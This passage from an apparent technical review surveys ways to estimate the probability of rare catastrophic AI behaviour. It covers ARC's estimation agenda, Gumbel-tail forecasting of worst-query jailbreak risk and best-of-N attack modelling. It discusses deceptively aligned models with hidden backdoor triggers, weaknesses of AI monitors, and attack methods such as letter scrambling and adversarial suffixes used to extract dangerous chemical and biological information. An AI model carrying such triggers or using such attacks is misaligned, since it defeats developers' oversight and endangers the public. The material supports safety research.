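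ARC's plan for catching it depends on four claims:

1. Testers can describe an input distribution that gives the trigger some small probability, even if they cannot write an input that contains it.
2. A fixed rule can recognize a catastrophic output.
3. Some method can estimate, from the model's internals, how probable such an output is under that distribution.
4. Developers can train the model to lower the estimate, and this will lower the real risk.

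For the articles, Hilton suggests filling in the unknown details at random. Suppose the model checks three details, and each one is right in one of every thousand random articles. All three are then right in one article in a billion, so a developer would need to sample about three billion articles for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior. Now suppose the developer knows that three neurons (single entries in the model's activations) each respond to a different one of the details, and that the behavior occurs when all three are active. In a sample of 100,000 articles, each neuron would be active about 100 times. Multiplying the three measured rates gives an estimate of one in a billion, with a relative error of about 17 percent, even though the sample almost certainly contains no article that triggers the behavior.

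Even a very crude estimate can be useful. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to produce by accident, so a deceptively aligned model would produce them far more often than a harmless one. If the probabilities were 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³⁰, estimates wrong by a factor of a million would still distinguish the two models.

Estimating a probability without finding an example could also help with training. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model on them. If the search finds no such inputs, the developers have nothing to train on. An estimate calculated from the model's internals could still guide training, provided it changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

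### A hash that nobody can reverse

A probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an example is infeasible. SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into a 256-bit string called a hash. Computing a hash is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen hash. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. If the hashes behave like random strings, a long random input produces any particular hash with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Finding such an input by trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so importance sampling would return zero.

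A computer can test part of this claim in minutes, because about one input in a million should give a hash that begins with 20 zero bits. The figure for all 256 bits is an extrapolation, which people trust because decades of attempts to find a pattern in the hashes have failed.

An estimate made without finding an example may not equal the true probability. Suppose a hash function maps random 256-bit strings to 256-bit hashes, so that there are as many possible inputs as hashes. If the function behaves randomly, about 37 percent of hashes have no input that produces them, so their true probability is zero. Other hashes have one input, or two, or more. The average probability over all hashes is 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is only the best available guess for a particular hash.

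The comparison with a dangerous model fails because a trained trigger is not random. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the hash of a message equals a number stored in its parameters. If the number was drawn at random, the behavior will never occur in practice. If someone instead chose a secret passphrase, stored its hash and plans to send the passphrase after release, the behavior will occur whenever they send it. The two stored numbers look equally random, so examining the parameters would not reveal how each number was chosen, and therefore which model is dangerous.

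The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate, and hopes to correct the estimate with information about how training produced the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, gives a further reason to watch training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than running it would. If a model's parameters were scrambled this way, a developer who saw only the finished model would learn nothing from its internals.

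Ordinary training may well produce triggers that are easier to see than a stored hash, such as the three neurons in Hilton's example. If so, the case for estimation depends on finding such patterns in real models. The hash example shows only that a probability can be known when no example can be found, and it doesn't help with finding these patterns.

### The detector's own mistakes

Writing a rule that recognizes the behavior is trivial when the behavior is a single output token, but it is a research problem when the behavior is a catastrophe. ARC imagines an engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm, with a weaker but trusted AI system as the detector. The detector would have more time than the assistant, could question it about each part of its plan and run experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. ARC assumes the detector is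 too slow to run on every output after release, so the developers need an estimate in advance.

The estimate can still be useful if the detector misses most catastrophes, as long as it has some chance of catching each one. If the detector recognizes one dangerous action in a thousand, the estimate is a thousand times too low, but it would still distinguish a deceptively aligned model from a harmless one. If the only dangerous actions the model takes are ones the detector can never recognize, the estimate is zero.

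False alarms are a problem even if they are rare. Suppose harmless outputs set off the detector once in a billion inputs, while a deceptively aligned model reveals its deception once in a trillion. The estimates for the harmless and the dangerous model would differ by only 0.1 percent, and no method in the previous section is close to that accurate.

ARC has put little work into detectors because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail. Its main idea for improving them is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks harmless for the usual reasons or because the model made it look that way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It also admits to having no explanation of how the idea would work.

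### Triggers that no test distribution contains

A useful distribution has to concentrate on realistic inputs without leaving out the trigger. A distribution over random strings of tokens includes every possible input, but almost all of those strings are gibberish, so the estimate would mostly describe how the model handles noise.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, a former ARC researcher doubts that testers can estimate a behavior's probability without finding an example of it. The researcher argues that it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every input looks realistic, and even harder to predict that a model might misbehave somewhere on that distribution when nobody can name an input that would make it do so.

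The critique repeats an example from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. A model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but testers can't write the input because they don't know the factors. If they inserted random numbers of the right length, the chance of hitting a factor would be about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would be that small, so training the model to lower it would have no noticeable effect.

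The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has two replies. One, in *Competing with sampling* (2025), is that testers should be able to use distributions they can describe but cannot draw from. For example, an estimation method might be able to work from the description "messages that contain the factors of RSA-2048" alone. This would cover the RSA-2048 trigger only if someone thought of it.

The other reply, from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, is meant to cover triggers that nobody has thought of. If a model is set to respond to some future input, it must contain information about that input, and the estimate should include that information. ARC's standard is to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. *Low Probability Estimation* was written by someone who worked at ARC for a year and still could not explain what this standard means. On the clearest reading, the model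 has its own probability for the trigger and the developer has to extract it. That requires getting a model to reveal information it might conceal, which is an old problem, and it is unclear how estimating probabilities over a distribution would help.

### Facts that are not in the model

The critic's biggest worry is whether such an estimate is feasible. *Low Probability Estimation* proposes a test case, which is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, when sent ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A huge variety of stories could lead to that ending, and the critic sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

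Even a perfect understanding of a model may not be enough to estimate the probability of a behavior, because the probability also depends on what people write. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times as high. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how often the properties occur together in people's prompts.

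*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests learning such facts from data. Training may have shaped a model to look safe, so a developer should not assume that it will behave similarly on new inputs. Nobody has shaped users' prompts this way, so ordinary statistics are good enough for them. This is reasonable for common properties, but two examples of a property are too few to measure how it combines with others. The account also says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

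Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is also at least NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution. ARC agrees that no method is likely to work for every program, and aims instead for estimates good enough to reveal when a model would cause harm deliberately. This goal makes NP-hardness less of an obstacle, but the plan then depends on the unclear standard of having as much information as the model does.

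### Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk

Training a model against an estimate can change the model in ways that make the estimate wrong. Suppose three independent conditions, each with probability 0.01, together cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the correct estimate, 10⁻⁶. Training then reduces each condition's probability to 0.001 but makes the three always occur together. The estimate falls by a factor of a thousand, to 10⁻⁹, while the true probability rises by the same factor, to 10⁻³.

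Training against an estimate favors any change that lowers it, including changes that exploit the estimator's errors, so this outcome could arise without anyone intending it. *Low Probability Estimation* warns of this danger but also calls training against such estimates promising. When triggers are too rare to find, training against even an imperfect estimate could work better than adversarial training, as long as nobody mistakes the estimate for the real probability.

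ARC again proposes monitoring training. If an algorithm detected that the three conditions had become linked, the estimator could then stop treating them as independent. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the full plan as monitoring training for new structure, converting that structure into advice for the estimator, and then training the model against the improved estimate. The advice has to be updated for every change that training makes, or the model will drift toward whatever the estimator doesn't account for.

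### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Researchers can estimate some quantities by running a model on N random inputs and averaging the results. The principle is the conjecture that, for any such quantity, some other algorithm can do at least as well in about the same time by working out the answer from the model's structure. ARC calls such an algorithm "mechanistic".

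ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a model takes n-bit inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm should estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs have been tested and there is no reason to assume the others give similar outputs. If the output really is always 1, the algorithm needs to be given the reason before it can estimate 1. The approach is meant to be this cautious because a deceptively aligned model's behavior on tested inputs is a bad guide to its behavior on other inputs.

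The conjecture therefore allows the algorithm some advice, in the form of a string no longer than roughly the model's own parameters. The string could cheat by simply containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the model's input into a context c and a random part x, and requires accurate answers for randomly chosen contexts that the advice cannot anticipate. If M(c, x) is the output and G(c) is the algorithm's estimate of its average over x, the requirement is

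average over c of [G(c) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

The right-hand side is the squared error of naive sampling with N inputs. In a stronger version of the conjecture, a second algorithm produces the advice while the model trains, and takes at most about as long as training. Without a requirement like this, good advice might exist but be impossible to find.

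Meeting this requirement would not be enough to estimate the probability of rare behaviors. If a behavior has probability P, an estimate from N samples has an expected squared error of about P/N, whereas always guessing zero has a squared error of P², so guessing zero is better whenever P is below 1/N. With P = 10⁻⁹ and a million samples, the squared error is about 10⁻¹⁵ for sampling and 10⁻¹⁸ for guessing zero. The LessWrong post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* also notes how accurate a guess of zero is by this measure. An algorithm could therefore match sampling without giving a useful estimate for any behavior rarer than one in N. ARC expects that an algorithm able to match sampling on every model would do far better than sampling on trained models, because they have so much structure to exploit, but the principle does not guarantee this.

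### Networks with random weights

The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on the earlier experiments, is a different person.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function to every entry. The researchers drew all the weights at random and did no training. The goal was to estimate a network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

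The method, cumulant propagation, estimates the mean of the network's output without running the network on any input. It describes the activations at each layer with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The cumulants of the input are known exactly. The algorithm uses them to approximate the cumulants of the first layer, uses those for the second layer, and continues to the output. The covariance propagation that performed poorly on small transformers is the version that stops at second order.

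In a network with n entries per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the best version of their method reaches a given squared error about n times faster than sampling. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a required squared error of at most about 1/n². It does not cover ReLU, the standard activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, though they believe it could be extended to do so.

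The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256, with reference values estimated from about 17 billion samples per network. For the same amount of arithmetic, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code for the hardware.

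In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability near 2 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was below 30 percent. Naive sampling with the same amount of computation would have about a 1 percent chance of producing such an event, and would need roughly six million samples to match the method's accuracy. The method continued to outperform every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

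This result is much better than any in the previous section, and it needed no correction fitted to known answers. But it depends on the networks being random. When thousands of independent random weights feed into each activation, the activations are close to normal, their departures from normality are small and predictable, and nothing in the network resembles a trigger.

The Alignment Research Center has similar results for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling at estimating the fraction of possible solutions that satisfy a random logic puzzle, and the chance that every output of a random one-layer network is active. Its method for estimating the permanent, a quantity calculated from a matrix, still performs much worse than sampling.

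### From random weights to trained ones

Every network starts with random weights, so ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would update the estimate each time training changes the weights, is still missing. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm leaves these out. There are too many to track them all, since a layer with 256 activations has about 175 million combinations of four different activations and about 400 trillion of eight. The advice would have to identify the few that matter.

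Wu and colleagues tried training with such estimates in one experiment, where a random network of width 8 learned to imitate another of width 16. They used the estimated error in place of sampled examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates got worse as the smaller network became less random. If so, the method loses accuracy in the situation where ARC wants to use it. The experiment also involved no rare or dangerous behavior, so it did not test whether training against an estimate makes a network safer.

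ARC's most advanced reported result for trained networks is a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights. Commercial language models have dozens of layers, and training changes nearly all of their weights. They also produce long responses and use other software. Hilton agreed with a questioner at his talk that handling all of this "sounds kind of scarily ambitious".

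*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator fails, someone points out the structure responsible, and the estimator uses that information to get the right answer. It describes solving some simple examples as a major advance and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

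## Forecasting the worst queries from the tail of a small test

A developer can estimate how risky a model's worst queries are without understanding its internals or ever seeing it misbehave. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a test tends to rise in a regular way as the test grows. If the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in ten thousand, then 100,000 queries will probably include an even riskier one. Their Gumbel-tail method estimates how much riskier by fitting a straight line to the highest results of a small test and extending it.

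### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method has five steps:

1. Draw m queries from the input distribution and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Rank the scores, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all possible queries would score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the estimated share on the other.
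5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues do not state the rule in step 3. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred it from the points on the graph that Jones and colleagues published.

With natural logarithms, −log p is 13.8 when p is one in a million, 9.2 when p is one in ten thousand, 0.7 when p is one half and 0 when p is 1. Taking the negative logarithm again turns the first three values into scores of −2.6, −2.2 and 0.4, and the score grows without limit as p approaches 1. Every point on the extended line therefore converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 1.

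Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, which statisticians call the survival probability. The fitted line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, and since log(1/n) = −log n,

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues write the last formula with log n − b, which is a sign error, because the line before it implies log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version.

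Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law. Because 1/a is negative, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor.

Researchers can use the line to forecast all three risk measures. The forecast worst-query risk is the probability that corresponds to Q(n). To forecast behavior frequency, a researcher chooses a threshold and uses the line to find the share of queries above it. To forecast aggregate risk, a researcher simulates n queries, taking the elicitation probabilities of the top 1/m from the line and the rest from the test results.

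### From 1,000 queries to a million

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 percent have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 0.1 percent have one above 10⁻⁴. Two points define a line, so this example skips the fitting. As the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000, −log₁₀ p for the worst query falls from 6 to 4, a reduction of one third. The ratio is the same whatever the base of the logarithm. On this line, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces −log₁₀ p by another third.

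| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.000001 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.0001 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The formula gives the same results with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 0.994 instead of 0.002.

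The same line forecasts that about one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 0.1, and about one in 100 million has one above 0.3. Tripling the threshold makes queries above it about 40 times rarer, so a modest error in the line can produce a large error in their forecast frequency.

For a million queries, the aggregate risk is about 73 percent, although the forecast for the worst query is only 6.5 percent. The riskiest 0.1 percent of queries account for more than 90 percent of the expected harm, and a test of 1,000 queries would include only about one of them.

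The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in the test results. If the top 0.1 percent began at 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 0.065 to 0.013. If it began at 10⁻³·⁵, the forecast would rise to 0.20. In a real test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover only the range between one query in 100 and one in 1,000, and chance determines which queries are among them.

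Whatever the test results, the formula implies that the worst query's elicitation probability approaches 1 as n grows, because n^(1/a) shrinks toward zero. In the example, the forecast passes 0.5 at about 2.4 billion queries, less than a day of ChatGPT messages at the volume Chatterji and colleagues counted. The forecast may be wrong for a particular system. If a filter blocked nine out of ten harmful responses at random, no query could have an elicitation probability above 0.1. The forecast would still pass 0.1 after 2.6 million queries, and the small test would not reveal the limit because all its results would be far below it.

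### Why the tail might be straight

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is similar to the central limit theorem, but for maximums instead of averages. It says that if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must be one of three types. Distributions with very heavy tails lead to one type, and many distributions with a firm upper limit lead to another. Many distributions in between, including the normal and the exponential, lead to the third, called the Gumbel type.

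Under a Gumbel distribution, the probability of a value above x is

1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

and μ and β set the distribution's location and spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

which is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The scores of individual queries do not have to follow a Gumbel distribution themselves. If the highest of k queries does, its probability of passing a very high score is about k times that of a single query. On a logarithmic scale, the two tails differ only by the constant log k, so both are straight.

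Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores lead to the Gumbel type. The theorem does not establish this, and their argument is an analogy with scaling laws, in which a language model's prediction error falls as a power law as training computation increases. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimization, so −log p might fall as a power law in the number of queries. This is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether the power law holds.

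Even if a distribution leads to the Gumbel type, its tail may be curved in the range that matters. If scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one query in 100 would score above 2.33 and one in 1,000 above 3.09. A straight line through those two points forecasts 5.38 for one in a million. The correct value is 4.75, and a score above 5.38 would occur only once in about 27 million queries.

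### Forecasts of dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests wrote the 100,000 queries for each question. To imitate attackers who did not already know the answer, they removed queries that contained the answer's key term. They then measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

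To test forecasts of worst-query risk, the researchers divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the simulated deployment. They also compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal fit, which assumes all the scores follow a normal distribution. That fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten riskiest.

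These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten:

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail method was typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 240 for the log-normal fit. Its typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit hardly improved. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but that is easy to achieve when most of the probabilities are tiny.

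The forecast errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72 percent. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method overestimated the risk more often than not in this experiment.

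The methods differed most in forecasting behavior frequency. The researchers made these forecasts only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, so a typical test of m queries would contain no such query. The Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the log-normal fit by a factor of about 4,500. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the Gumbel-tail error to a factor of about 2.4. A developer with only one test set could not do this, but the improvement shows that much of the error comes from which queries the test happens to include.

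For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. This slightly understates the true aggregate risk for the largest deployments, because no simulated query can be worse than the worst of the 100,000. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of about 19.

The forecasts of worst-query and aggregate risk used the probability of one fixed sentence. The forecasts of behavior frequency used the probability of one keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. The keyword's probability is higher, but it corresponds to an attack only if users can write the beginning of the model's response. Both measures are good for testing whether tails are straight, but they don't estimate how often the models would help someone make a weapon.

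### Forecasts from sampled responses

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. For each setting, they sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 responses to each where fewer than ten queries had produced the keyword. They left out cases where any of the first 100 queries produced the keyword at least half the time, since a developer would not need a forecast to notice the problem.

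The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest elicitation probability in the test as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. These errors are much smaller than those in the main experiment, partly because the simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries. The probabilities were also higher, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

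The most useful result is that the method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75 percent of the cases where some query in the simulated deployment had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no test query did. That rate alone doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, because a method that always forecast more than 0.5 would reach 100 percent. But in these cases the forecasts were off by only 0.15 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.73 when the highest value in the test was used as the forecast.

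Sampling can also create a misleading tail. Suppose every query has an elicitation probability of exactly 1 percent, and a developer samples 100 responses to each. The highest number of responses showing the behavior would usually be five or six among 1,000 queries, and six or seven among 10,000. The highest measured probability would rise with the number of queries even though all the queries were equally risky. Comparing the forecast with another set of 100-response counts would not reveal the mistake, because those counts would have the same kind of sampling error. A developer could check for it by drawing fresh responses to the ten highest-scoring queries.

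Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed for repeated sampling by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the top ten, or by using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues later developed importance sampling for this kind of estimate.

Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared generating many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku to generating fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a small sample of each model's queries to forecast which option would find the query with the higher elicitation probability. The forecasts were right in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79 percent where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. In this experiment, the forecasts were slightly too high on average, and this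 bias grew the further they extended beyond the test.

### Repeated attempts at the same requests

Attackers can also resend a harmful request until one attempt succeeds. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast what share of a fixed list of requests will succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that θ, a request's probability of success per attempt, varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.

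A request with success probability θ fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that have never succeeded after N attempts. For large N, this share is approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The part in brackets does not depend on N, so α alone determines how quickly the share shrinks. A low α means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero, and these take a very large number of attempts to succeed.

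If 40 percent of requests have never succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts will multiply that share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, leaving about 16 percent after 1,000 attempts. A naive forecast would treat the observed success rates as exact. It would therefore give every request that failed all 100 attempts a success probability of zero, and would stay at about 40 percent however many attempts the attacker made.

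Feng and colleagues tested their model on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations to obtain reference values. They then used 100 attempts per request to forecast the percentage of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The Beta forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the naive forecasts. In one combination with GPT-4.1-mini, the true figure was 92.6 percent, the Beta forecast was 89.4 and the naive forecast was 77.2.

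More attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that scrambles and recapitalizes letters had a lower success rate on the first attempt than one that adds a machine-written suffix. By 15 attempts, the scrambling attack had succeeded on more requests.

The Beta and Gumbel-tail methods depend on opposite ends of the distribution. After many attempts, nearly all the easy requests have already succeeded, so the Beta forecast depends on how many requests are very hard to break. The Gumbel-tail forecast depends only on the ten easiest queries in the test. The smaller errors that Feng and colleagues reported therefore do not show that their model would forecast worst-query risk better. They also extrapolated by only a factor of ten.

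A Beta curve can fit poorly when the distribution of success rates has two humps, with unusually many requests that almost always succeed or almost never do. Feng and colleagues suspect this pattern in the three combinations that did not clearly pass their test of fit. The forecasts for those combinations were still better than the naive ones, but most of the remaining errors across the experiment were underestimates. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 attempts in an early version of their experiment were the same attempt repeated, because the prompt never changed and the target model's temperature was zero.

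### Why a forecast comes out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically why the Gumbel-tail method makes errors. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the ten highest scores from one test to the next, and this part usually raises the forecast. The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of one in 1,001, but that query is about 1.8 times rarer than this when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest is only about 5 percent rarer than its assigned position. The ten scores therefore cover a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, and the fitted line rises too steeply. A different rule for assigning positions can remove this bias but not the variation between tests.

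The shape of the tail is another source of error. The line predicts scores that are too high if the real scores rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, as they do under a normal distribution, and too low if they rise faster and faster. A developer cannot tell from ten points whether the curve keeps bending beyond them.

The most serious problem for safety is that the test can miss a rare kind of query entirely. If one query in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a random test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of including none, while 100,000 queries in deployment would include about ten. The ten highest scores in the test then come only from ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low even though the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

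Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one split of the prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

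Jones and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their main experiment. One possible reason is that a single model wrote all the queries for each of their questions from the same instructions, so the queries may have been more alike than those of real users. The behaviors and models also differed, so the comparison does not establish the cause, but it does show that a developer cannot count on the method to err on the side of caution.

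### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If ordinary queries carry little information about a rare kind, no formula based on ordinary queries can predict it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it so that the line through its highest test scores leads to the right answer:

1. Take a large set of queries and split it at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
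2. Score the queries and fit the usual line to the highest test scores.
3. Measure how far the line is from the highest deployment scores.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce this error, then make a new split and repeat.

Training could reduce the forecast error by making the riskiest test queries worse until they match the riskiest deployment queries. This happened when the researchers used a fixed split and no safeguard in an experiment where the model had to keep a password secret. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method prevents this by discarding any training signal that would raise a query's risk score. It also penalizes changes to the model's normal behavior.

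In the password experiment, each test had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were strong attacks produced by automated search, so most tests contained none. Training with the safeguard reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank by a factor of about 8. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk scores without using the forecast, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

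Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. A developer hardly needs an accurate forecast of a probability that small, so this experiment provides little evidence about how useful the method would be for a model that remains somewhat dangerous.

Schwarzer and Niekum's alternative, minimal-change training, is more informative on this point because it is meant to straighten the tail while changing the model little. On a version of the password task with a stricter system prompt, it lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average and the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. The typical error fell by about half in both cases. The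 models still answered normally, whereas the main method and ordinary safety training had both ruined the models' replies in earlier runs on these prompts.

The researchers also trained a small network to move through a grid while avoiding traps. Training for forecastability reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, and training only for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Training for forecastability had an advantage only after a further correction to the forecasts, fitted on the training layouts, raised the factors to 52 and 26 respectively. Ordinary training can thus make a tail more predictable as a side effect, though not always to the same extent, as the password experiment shows.

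In the password task, the score covered only the first token of the response, so a model could have lowered its score by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer responses from each of several models with four billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of its responses, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. The trained models did not reveal it in any of theirs.

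The training requires a deployment-sized set of queries, so the developer still needs large tests. It would be most useful to someone who later needs many forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of query used in training, including one case where the test set contained only the mildest kind. If a dangerous kind of query is also missing from the training data, the training has no forecast error from that kind to correct, and the line may remain far too low.

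## How well the forecasts have been checked at deployment scale

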